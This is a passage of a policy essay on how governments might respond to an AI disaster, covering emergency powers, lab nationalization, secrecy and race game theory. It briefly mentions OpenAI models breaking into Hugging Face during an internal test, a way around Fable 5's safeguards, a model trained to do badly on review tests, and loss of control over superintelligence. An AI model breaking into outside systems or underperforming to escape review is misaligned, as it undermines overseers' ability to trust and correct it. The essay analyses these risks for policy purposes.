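They assume that the new spending cut the risk by 50%, on top of a 45% cut from older measures and a more watchful public. They also apply the method to the FBI's counterterrorism work alone, which cost about $3 billion and which they assume cut the risk by 90%.

| Size of attack | Loss | Attacks needed to justify the extra $75 billion | Attacks needed to justify the FBI's $3 billion |
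|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 6 or 7 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 6 or 7 a decade |
| 11 September | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 60 years |
| Nuclear bomb in New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 1,500 years |

In the twelve years after 2001, 54 cases came to light in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States. They killed 19 people, and most of the plots were small or far beyond the plotters' abilities. Mueller and Stewart conclude that the overall increase in counterterrorism spending was too large, though they find the FBI's share easier to defend and think hardened cockpit doors look worthwhile. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's whole counterterrorism effort and seem to add almost no safety.

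Defenders reply that the known plots are only those the government could disclose, and that security deters many others. Mueller and Stewart doubt that agencies hid their biggest successes, because the agencies eagerly publicized small ones. When the journalist Dana Priest asked officials for even general descriptions of secret plots they had stopped, she received none. On deterrence, Mueller and Stewart point out that there were few plots in the first months, before most of the new security was in place. This argument is less convincing, because American forces were attacking al-Qaeda's bases in Afghanistan by then, which could also explain why there were so few.

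The table's last row is harder to assess. Someone who believes that terrorists would otherwise destroy part of New York once in 33 years could defend the entire spending increase, provided it halved that risk. Mueller and Stewart think such an attack is very unlikely, and much of the money went to things like airport screening that would do little to stop it. But counting small plots cannot settle a disagreement about a rare catastrophe. The same dispute would arise over spending to prevent an AI disaster.

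Officials could have made calculations like these themselves. In 2010 a National Research Council committee praised the Department of Homeland Security's methods for assessing the risk of natural hazards but found none adequate for assessing the risk of terrorism.

Mueller and Stewart's *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011) includes an estimate that fear of flying and the extra screening had led to 2,300 deaths by the end of 2003, because people drove instead and driving is more dangerous.

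### Higgs's ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs used the idea of a ratchet, which turns easily one way and resists turning back, to explain why the American government grew so much in the twentieth century. The government expands suddenly in each great crisis and shrinks afterward, but usually not to its earlier size, or even to the size it would have reached had its earlier trend continued. Econlib's *Government Growth* explains that wartime powers tend to survive in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, and gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War.

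Some economists object that the spending figures don't show this. A commenter in a debate on Econlib (2014) held that only the Great Depression permanently changed the growth of government, while other crises were temporary shocks. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs answers that critics have mistaken a theory about government in general for one about spending. He may be right, but legal powers are harder to measure than budgets, so his theory is also harder to refute. Employment figures give it little support. The Independent Institute counts 1.9 million federal employees in 1950 and 3 million in 2024, but the population more than doubled, so the share of people working for the federal government fell.

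The powers of 2001 allow a more direct test. The military authorization, the new department and most of the Patriot Act fit the theory, but Section 215 does not. In February 2015, a year after PCLOB made its recommendation, the recommendation was still officially listed as "Not implemented" (Common Dreams, 2015). That May a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorized the bulk program, and on 1 June Section 215 briefly expired. The next day Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies and required the NSA to request those linked to particular suspects. The replacement worked badly, and the NSA suspended it in early 2019. In March 2020 the House, the Senate and President Trump failed to agree on a renewal, so Section 215 lapsed and the law went back to covering only the four kinds of business. Investigators could still use the broader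 power in cases that had begun earlier, but for new cases the 2001 expansion had been fully reversed after eighteen years.

Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 to give part of the secret collection a legal basis. It also had an expiry date, and it lapsed in June 2026. Members from both parties wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching the collected messages for information about Americans. They used the approaching deadline to press for this, and in *Keep Pushing*, Guariglia (2026) welcomed a ten-day extension in April as more time to fight. A deal seemed possible until President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had long supported the program turned against renewal, and the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198 (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance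 authority on path to lapse*, 2026).

The spying continued after the lapse because existing court orders allowed it until 17 March 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the end of 2026. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, said the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

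Both lapses were possible because the power had an expiry date and ended if no one renewed it. Neither followed from a judgment about whether the power worked. The trigger in 2020 was Trump's anger about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, and in 2026 it was an appointment. The clearest case of an agency giving up a power because of such a judgment is the NSA's bulk collection of Internet records, which the agency stopped renewing when it concluded that the records had limited value.

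### After an AI incident

If an AI system caused a deadly disaster, the proposals most likely to be adopted in the first weeks would be those that already had a draft and a sponsor. In Washington those include tighter chip controls and the 2024 recommendation of a Manhattan Project for AGI. A president could also use some existing legal powers over AI firms without a vote. A plan for investigating an AI accident jointly with China would need to be prepared in advance too, with agreed contacts and a text that officials could sign within days. Otherwise it would reach Congress about three years after the disaster, as the 9/11 Commission's report did after the attacks.

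Secrecy would probably do more damage in an AI program than it did at the NSA. The agency's phone-records program ran for almost twelve years before the public could debate it, and about two more before Congress ended it. In security terms, its worst fault was that it achieved little. A secret AI project might have a dangerous fault, and the outside researchers most likely to notice it would have no access.

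Legislators could attach expiry dates to emergency AI powers, but the four years that Congress first allowed for Section 215 would be far too long. Four years before December 2026, ChatGPT was a few days old. Annual renewal would suit the technology better, provided that members of Congress could see how officials had used the powers. Most of the public debate over renewing Section 215 in 2006 lacked that information. An expiry date also has less effect on a crash program than on a surveillance law. When Section 215 lapsed, the old rules came back, but if Congress let an AI program lapse, the models would still exist, and so would whatever a rival had built in response.

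## State control of AI laboratories, and secrecy

After a frightening AI incident, a president could take considerable control over American AI companies before Congress voted on anything. Nationalization means the state taking ownership or effective command of private AI development. "Soft" forms leave ownership private, and the Trump administration went some way toward them in 2026 although no AI disaster had happened. The table lists degrees of control from lightest to heaviest.

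| Degree of control | American legal tool | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement | The company's consent | Five developers share models with the Commerce Department | A company can refuse |
| Procurement pressure | Contract terms and a 2018 law on risky suppliers | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026 | Courts can review it |
| Control over who may use a model | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Fits models on American servers badly |
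| Directed production | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Ventilators, 2020 | Nobody has tried it on AI research |
| Classification | Secrecy laws for atomic energy and patents | Hydrogen bomb designs | No equivalent law for AI |
| Seizure | An act of Congress, with compensation | Steel mills, 1952 | The Supreme Court ruled against the president |

Testing agreements depend on goodwill. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and according to AI Law Wiki (2026) it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

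The Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers, and lets it allocate scarce supplies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how a president might use the act to direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Shareholders would still own the AI companies, but the government would control the companies' most important work. The act, read literally, seems to allow this, but it is much less certain that a president could do it without approval from Congress or the courts.

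A US president can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, but not a company's own research unless the company does it under a government contract. Forbidding publication would raise First Amendment objections. A writer in Just Security argued that the administration also could not lawfully require a license for AI models unless an existing statute authorized it or Congress passed a new law.

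### The steel mills

The Supreme Court set the main limit on seizure in 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and on 8 April President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman argued that the army needed the steel and that his powers as president and commander in chief allowed the seizure. No statute authorized it, and Congress had in 1947 decided against giving presidents such a power in labor disputes. On 2 June the Court ruled against Truman, six to three. The government returned the mills, and the workers struck for more than seven weeks.

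Lawyers still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and smallest when the action defies Congress's wishes. Where Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and whether the action is lawful depends on the circumstances. An order to seize OpenAI would probably fail in court today, because no statute allows it and Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

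After a disaster, Congress might remove that limit by passing a law, and it could act as fast as it did in September 2001. In 1943 it authorized the president to seize plants where labor disputes threatened war production. The Constitution would still require the government to pay for what it took, and a leading AI company would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Even a swift court victory might come too late for an AI company. The steel case took eight weeks, and the owners got their mills back. If a government held an AI laboratory for eight weeks, it could return the building and computers, but its officials would have seen the methods and might have copied the weights.

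### Nuclear secrecy

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the most cited precedent for a government AI project, but it nationalized very little. The Army started a new industry in 1942 and paid private firms to build and run most of it. DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. No company was selling atomic products, so the government had no customers to cut off and no shareholders to compensate. An AI project would have to take over businesses that already serve customers worldwide.

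Nationalization came after the war, when the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's fissionable material and nearly all the plants that made it. The act also made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even someone outside the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government relied on a successor to this law when it sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article for about six months, until others published similar material and the government dropped the case.

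Under another law, from 1951, the patent office can forbid an applicant to publish or discuss an invention. In recent years about 6,000 such orders have been in force. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device he had designed. The government withdrew it within months, after academics protested. These orders would cover little AI research, because a laboratory that keeps its model weights secret has no reason to describe them in a patent application.

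Congress could pass a born-secret law for AI, but it would work less well than the one for nuclear weapons. Making plutonium takes enormous factories, so a country that learned the secret still needed years to build them. Much of what laboratories know about training AI is already published, and many people who understand it live outside the United States.

### Proposals for a national project

Aschenbrenner expected the government's project to start by 2027 or 2028. He imagined something like defense contracting, in which the leading laboratories and cloud companies would join a common venture and a few hundred core researchers would move into a secure facility. He did not expect the state to buy the companies. His main reason for expecting the project was that he thought no start-up could protect superintelligence from foreign spies.

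In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the same idea official by calling for a Manhattan Project for AGI. It wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act for the supplies they needed. The recommendation did not address how to keep such a system under control or what would happen to firms that declined to join, although the rating would put their chip orders behind those of participating firms.

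Some people would rather share the project with allies. Aschenbrenner suggested a pact like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill secretly combined their countries' work on the bomb. That precedent is discouraging because most members of Congress had never heard of the agreement when they passed the 1946 act, which stopped the United States from sharing atomic information with Britain. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. An ally that joined a secret AI project would run the same risk, because legislators who didn't know about the agreement could pass a law that broke it.

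Nationalization also has supporters who care little about China. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues from the left that oligarchs should not own something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction. On the right, the Trump administration has taken shares in private companies, including about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Mike Masnick mocked Republicans for this in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Adam Thierer objects in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technology brings calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. After an incident, people who want public ownership for economic reasons could easily end up voting with people who want to beat China.

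### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The administration's 2026 actions began with a contract dispute. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Claude on their own terms, and also to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The threats were an odd combination, because the first implied that the military could not do without the company and the second that the company was too dangerous to buy from.

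Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to agree (Venable, *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026). When the company refused, Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk and told the Pentagon's contractors to stop all commercial activity with it, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). According to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026), one of the laws involved was the 2018 act that the government later used against DeepSeek.

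The courts have disagreed about the case. A California judge blocked the wider ban, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's label, and at a hearing in May two of its three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). In late August a judge ruled against the blacklisting, but the Pentagon still listed Anthropic as a risk in September, according to the OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026).

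### Early access to new models

The June order on early government access grew out of alarm over Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic had limited. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the White House reversed course to support some safety measures. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using secret tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The order states that it gives no power to require a license.

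Around the same time, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about these reports (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that CAISI would continue to test models for the government. In securitization terms, the audience for the government researchers' findings would narrow from the public to officials alone.

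The government took a much harsher measure ten days after the order. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that on the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

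The department did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on a rule that treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and on a type of letter that imposes a license requirement immediately. This theory fits model weights best, but Anthropic's weights never left its servers. Export controls have traditionally not covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House had passed a bill to cover them, which suggests that its members doubted existing law was enough.

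The facts were also disputed. Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks said the method could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed with Anthropic that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar capabilities, which makes the official explanation harder to accept. But a White House official described the order as a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate, and the government may have had evidence it did not share.

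The administration eased the block on Mythos first, and both models were available again on 1 July. Anthropic may have dealt with the problem, or officials may have overreacted. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the government published neither the evidence for the order nor its reasons for lifting it.

OpenAI responded by releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, despite the June order's disclaimer. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) makes the same case in *Lawfare*. The label seems accurate, since a company that has watched a competitor lose its two best products overnight will treat a request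 as an instruction. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* adds that this is the worst kind of licensing, because the companies cannot know in advance what would make a model too dangerous to release.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration finished its testing framework at the end of July and showed it to companies in Washington on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish the details. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the documents and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

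On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of withheld records. The framework is a seven-page Word document, and another 28 records are messages telling laboratories which trusted partners may have early access to a model. The government's letter warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. The record it identified as covering the system's legal authority is a draft of the June order.

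Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A company that could read the test questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape review, and a published list of weaknesses would help hackers. These reasons don't explain hiding who takes part, what they agreed to and which law allows it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the large companies have read the rules, while most open-source developers have not. Allied governments have not seen them either. Conner asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments, which matters because a foreign testing body might find problems that American testers miss.

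### What prompted each step

| Action in 2026 | What prompted it | Did it answer an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's supply-chain label, 27 February | Contract dispute over surveillance and weapons | No |
| Order on early access, 2 June | Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do | No, the model had harmed nobody |
| Export controls on two models, 12 June to 1 July | Report of a way around safeguards | Partly; researchers had shown a flaw, but there was no known attack |
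| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | Government request over hacking risks | No |
| Testing framework, 31 July | Deadline in the June order | No |

The June order had already set a deadline of 1 August for the framework when OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Officials finished the framework ten days after the admission, but that timing alone doesn't show that the incident prompted it.

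None of these steps required a foreign culprit. An American company's description of its own product had more effect than the Chinese spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, which had not led Washington to take any new control over the laboratories. The order still framed the matter in national terms, promising to enhance American "global AI dominance". This suggests that a president could extend control over the laboratories after an accident at home and justify it by citing the contest with China, without accusing China of causing the accident.

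### The safety case for central control

The best argument for central control is the risk of theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights. The thief would have a model that cost billions to train and could remove its safeguards. Barnett and Scher oppose a national project, but they rate the risk of misuse as low under one and high if private companies continue much as they do now. They think a central project could apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep dangerous models from spreading.

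A single project would also end the rivalry between American companies. If Anthropic stops work on a risky model for six months, its customers can go to OpenAI. A project with no domestic competitor would not face that loss. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance a year of a serious accident. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is about 9.6%. A merged project would be safer as long as its own annual risk stayed below 9.6%, which is more than four times the risk at each company. But it would also have five companies' computing power behind one model, and officials who had created it to beat China might be no more willing to stop than the companies were.

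The Manhattan Project's guards and censors kept the bomb secret from the public, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium design, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. Putting the best researchers and weights in one place protects them from ordinary hackers, but a foreign intelligence service then knows exactly where to look. Tighter security would still help a good deal, and a government could provide it to private laboratories without taking them over. The June order moved in that direction by offering developers protection against insiders and spies while the government held their models.

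### What secrecy does to safety

Secrecy can stop people from learning about the dangers they have to handle. In 1944 Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and saw large tanks of uranium solution. The Army had not told the staff what they were making, and they did not know that water makes a chain reaction possible with much less uranium. Los Alamos sent Richard Feynman, who insisted that the plant could not be safe unless its engineers learned the physics. The officers agreed, and the engineers redesigned the plant. The secrecy could have led to a fatal accident, which was avoided mainly because a visitor from another secret site happened to see the tanks.

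In 1975 an accident damaged the fuel in a reactor near Leningrad and revealed weaknesses in the reactor's design. Soviet authorities did not adequately explain these weaknesses to operators of other reactors of the same type, including those at Chernobyl.

An AI project would face the same problem, because the flaws that matter may appear only when many people use or examine a model. Outside researchers helped reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in. During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic could show the research paper to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity, according to the think tank CEPA. If the paper had been classified, officials would have been the only judges of their own decision. Clearance requirements would also shut out many insiders. Rozenshtein notes that a ban on foreign nationals could exclude some of the researchers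 a laboratory needs to fix the flaw that worried the government.

Another gap in the 2026 system is that it checks models when a company is about to release them. OpenAI's July break-ins came from an internal test, and the first began the day after the report that GPT-5.6 was cleared for broad launch. In June, Theo Bearman of the think tank IAPS had urged the NSA to consider models that companies never plan to release, since laboratories use their most capable systems internally first. Secrecy makes the gap harder to notice, because outsiders cannot confirm whether the framework covers such models.

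Central control also concentrates power. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee. This has not happened, but under current rules voters would have no way to find out if it did. A president could also hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's. If there were only a single project, no competitor would be left to object. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a lasting, harmful concentration of power as high for a national project and medium for private development. They also rate the risk of war from a national project as high, largely because rivals would see it as a bid for dominance.

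Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether the government should build a central project, but proposes ways to make one less dangerous. Technical staff would have to report at regular intervals, whenever computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a predetermined list. Researchers could raise safety concerns through a dissent channel, where someone else would present the case to protect the researcher's identity. Staff or leaders could call an emergency halt. A board of technical experts, with legal power from Congress, would have to approve each new training run. A separate team would work on ways to verify an international agreement, so that the project could switch from racing to negotiating.

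These are good rules, and the board is the most important because it could overrule officials who want to go faster. It is also the safeguard most likely to be left out in an emergency. A president acting alone could set up the reporting system in a week, but only Congress can give the board binding authority. Under the steel case, a president who wanted to seize a laboratory would also need Congress's vote, so legislators could make the board a condition of that vote.

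## How one state's crash program speeds up another's

If the United States responded to the blackout in Columbus with a crash AI program, Chinese officials would have to guess its purpose. American officials would call it defensive, but they would say that even if it weren't. China's safest assumption would be that the United States wanted an AI able to overpower China, and its safest response would be to start its own program. The United States would then face the Chinese program it had feared, and might expand the American one.

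Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts it with safety at home, where a household can put bars on its windows without making its neighbors feel less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that large could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a fleet, Britain correctly saw it as a threat, but often overlooked how threatening its own navy looked to Germany.

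The dilemma is worse when leaders don't know they are in one. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which only burglars need to fear. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence that the Soviets planned aggression. A president who thought of an AI program as purely defensive could draw the same conclusion about China if it protested.

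Jervis thought the security dilemma eased when states could tell defensive weapons, such as forts, from offensive ones. An AI that finds flaws in software can be used to repair its owner's networks or break into someone else's, and an outsider cannot tell which it is for. The dilemma also eases when states can count each other's weapons. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific, and each side could check the other's ships and harbors. AI is much harder to count, and Rendall and colleagues add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers were already inside its systems. In that case, both sides could expect to win.

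A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, opponents of a crash program for the hydrogen bomb believed that the American margin of safety was wide enough that a Soviet lead would not endanger the country. Supporters replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Much of the argument about racing to build advanced AI is also about how bad it would be to come second.

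### What a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race as a game. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The AI works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

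Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It can expect:

- by overtaking: s − Δ
- by letting the leader win: (1 − e)s

The follower does better by overtaking whenever es is greater than Δ, where e is enmity, s is the leader's safety level and Δ is its lead. The leader can therefore set its safety level no higher than Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the follower would cut corners and win.

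| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

The teams in the paper know the exact size of the lead, but governments have to act on estimates. A leader that is 0.5 ahead but believes it is only 0.1 ahead would choose the safety level in the second row, raising the chance of disaster from 50% to 90% although its rival was no stronger than before. Blaming the rival can do similar damage by raising enmity, and the two errors multiply. If an incident led a country with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5 to believe that its lead was 0.2 and its enmity 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 20% to 80%.

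Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's. If the United States is ahead, American anger at China does not by itself make American AI less safe. American AI becomes less safe when Chinese leaders, after accusations and embargoes, find an American victory intolerable, or when Americans assume that they do. A false accusation could make the accuser less safe in this way.

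Knowledge can also increase the danger. When two teams are bitter enemies (enmity 1) and capability matters as much as corner-cutting, the paper's formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and 67% if both teams know everything. Governments know something about their own programs, so it is more useful to compare knowing only one's own capability with knowing the rival's too. At an enmity of 0.5, learning the rival's capability reduces the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%. Between bitter enemies it makes no difference, and if capability matters twice as much as corner-cutting, it raises the chance from 33% to 42%. This is because a leader that can see a rival close behind will take risks it might otherwise avoid.

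That is a reason not to assume that openness always calms a race. But the teams in this game can only choose how careful to be. They cannot agree to stop, and governments would want the information mostly to help them reach such an agreement.

### Why a worse disaster may not deter anyone

In Tan's model, a catastrophe harms both countries whoever deploys first, so it doesn't affect a country's choice between leading and following. With the figures used earlier (a cost of 1, a catastrophe of 100 and a 50% chance of safety), each country prefers to go first if the prize is worth more than 2, but expects to gain from deploying only if it is worth more than 102. Between those values, both countries rush to deploy an AI that they expect to make them worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A warning shot that doubled the expected damage would raise the top of the range to 202.

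In Tan's model, waiting doesn't protect any country. Under nuclear deterrence, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the more terrible a war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes.

The disaster would cancel out even if the loser got a share of the prize, because it would still harm both countries equally, though Tan blames this mainly on the winner taking all. Sharing only raises the prize at which going first becomes worthwhile. In the example, giving the loser 25% raises that threshold from 2 to 4, and giving it 40% raises it to 10. The loser would have to get 49.5% for the threshold to reach 202, the prize at which a planner who cared about both countries would deploy.

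The more important assumption is that the rival will certainly deploy, with the same risk, if you wait. Suppose instead that it would do so with probability q, and that if nobody deploys, nobody gains or loses anything. If the winner takes all, a country then prefers to go first when the prize V is greater than

(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of building the AI, D the cost of a catastrophe to each country and π the chance that the AI is safe. Tan's result is the special case in which q is 1.

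| Chance the rival deploys if you wait | Prize needed to go first, catastrophe of 100 | Prize needed, catastrophe of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 12 | 22 |
| 50% | 52 | 102 |
| 0% | 102 | 202 |

Even a 10% chance that the rival would hold back makes the size of the disaster matter again to a country's decision to race. A warning shot can therefore slow a race if each country thinks the other might stop. It has no effect if each is sure that the other will go ahead, and it speeds the race up if each also thinks its own AI is safer. A senator who responds to an incident by saying that China will never stop is assuming that q, the probability that the rival goes ahead, is 1.

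Tan proposes changing the payoffs directly by requiring developers to post a bond before deploying an AI. They would forfeit it if the AI had no independent safety certificate. To make a country as careful as the planner, the bond would have to equal twice the cost of the catastrophe to each country. Tan admits nobody could pay that much, though a smaller bond would help. The other proposal is a treaty to share the winnings. Both would work better between companies than between great powers, because no court could collect a bond from the United States or China, and a country that had gained total dominance could ignore the treaty.

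Winning an AI race may also bring less advantage than Tan assumes. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that advanced AI would not end nuclear deterrence. An attacker trying to disarm a careful nuclear power would have to destroy nearly all its weapons at once, using a plan that nobody could test. The defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks. If Fearon is right, the loser of an AI race could still deter an invasion, and coming second would be bad but survivable. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that a government's beliefs matter more than the truth, since a state that wrongly feared losing its deterrent might still attack to prevent the loss.

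### A problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, but conclude that racing would be self-defeating. A rival that saw such an advantage coming would have reason to attack before the project was finished. If the builders lost control of the system, it would be stronger than any army. Even if they kept control, a handful of people would have the power to overthrow their own government.

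They also argue that if foreign spies can get into the project, the rival keeps up and racing gains nothing, but if the project is too secure for spies, the rival has a stronger reason to attack it. The tight security that advocates of a national project want could therefore make war more likely.

Katzke and Futerman think the contest over superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side most wants both to hold back, and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose, adapting their figures, that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race 1, while racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth nothing. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 1 + p, so restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine, or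 about 11%.

The conclusion depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If it were 8, a country would need to be 33% sure that its rival wouldn't race before holding back itself. If it were more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. People who want to race usually believe something like this, because they think that if the United States won alone, it could control its AI, deter an attack and remain a democracy.

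Another of their examples shows how a single estimate can determine whether a state builds superintelligence. An American government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build. If it put China's chance at 5%, it would hold back. An incident that people blamed on China could raise the estimate from 5% to 20% even if neither the technology nor China's plans had changed.

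### Can anyone check?

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification, or checking that a rival is keeping an agreement, need not be perfect, since the trust required may be low. They think an enormous data center would be hard to hide from satellites, and that whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide more evidence.

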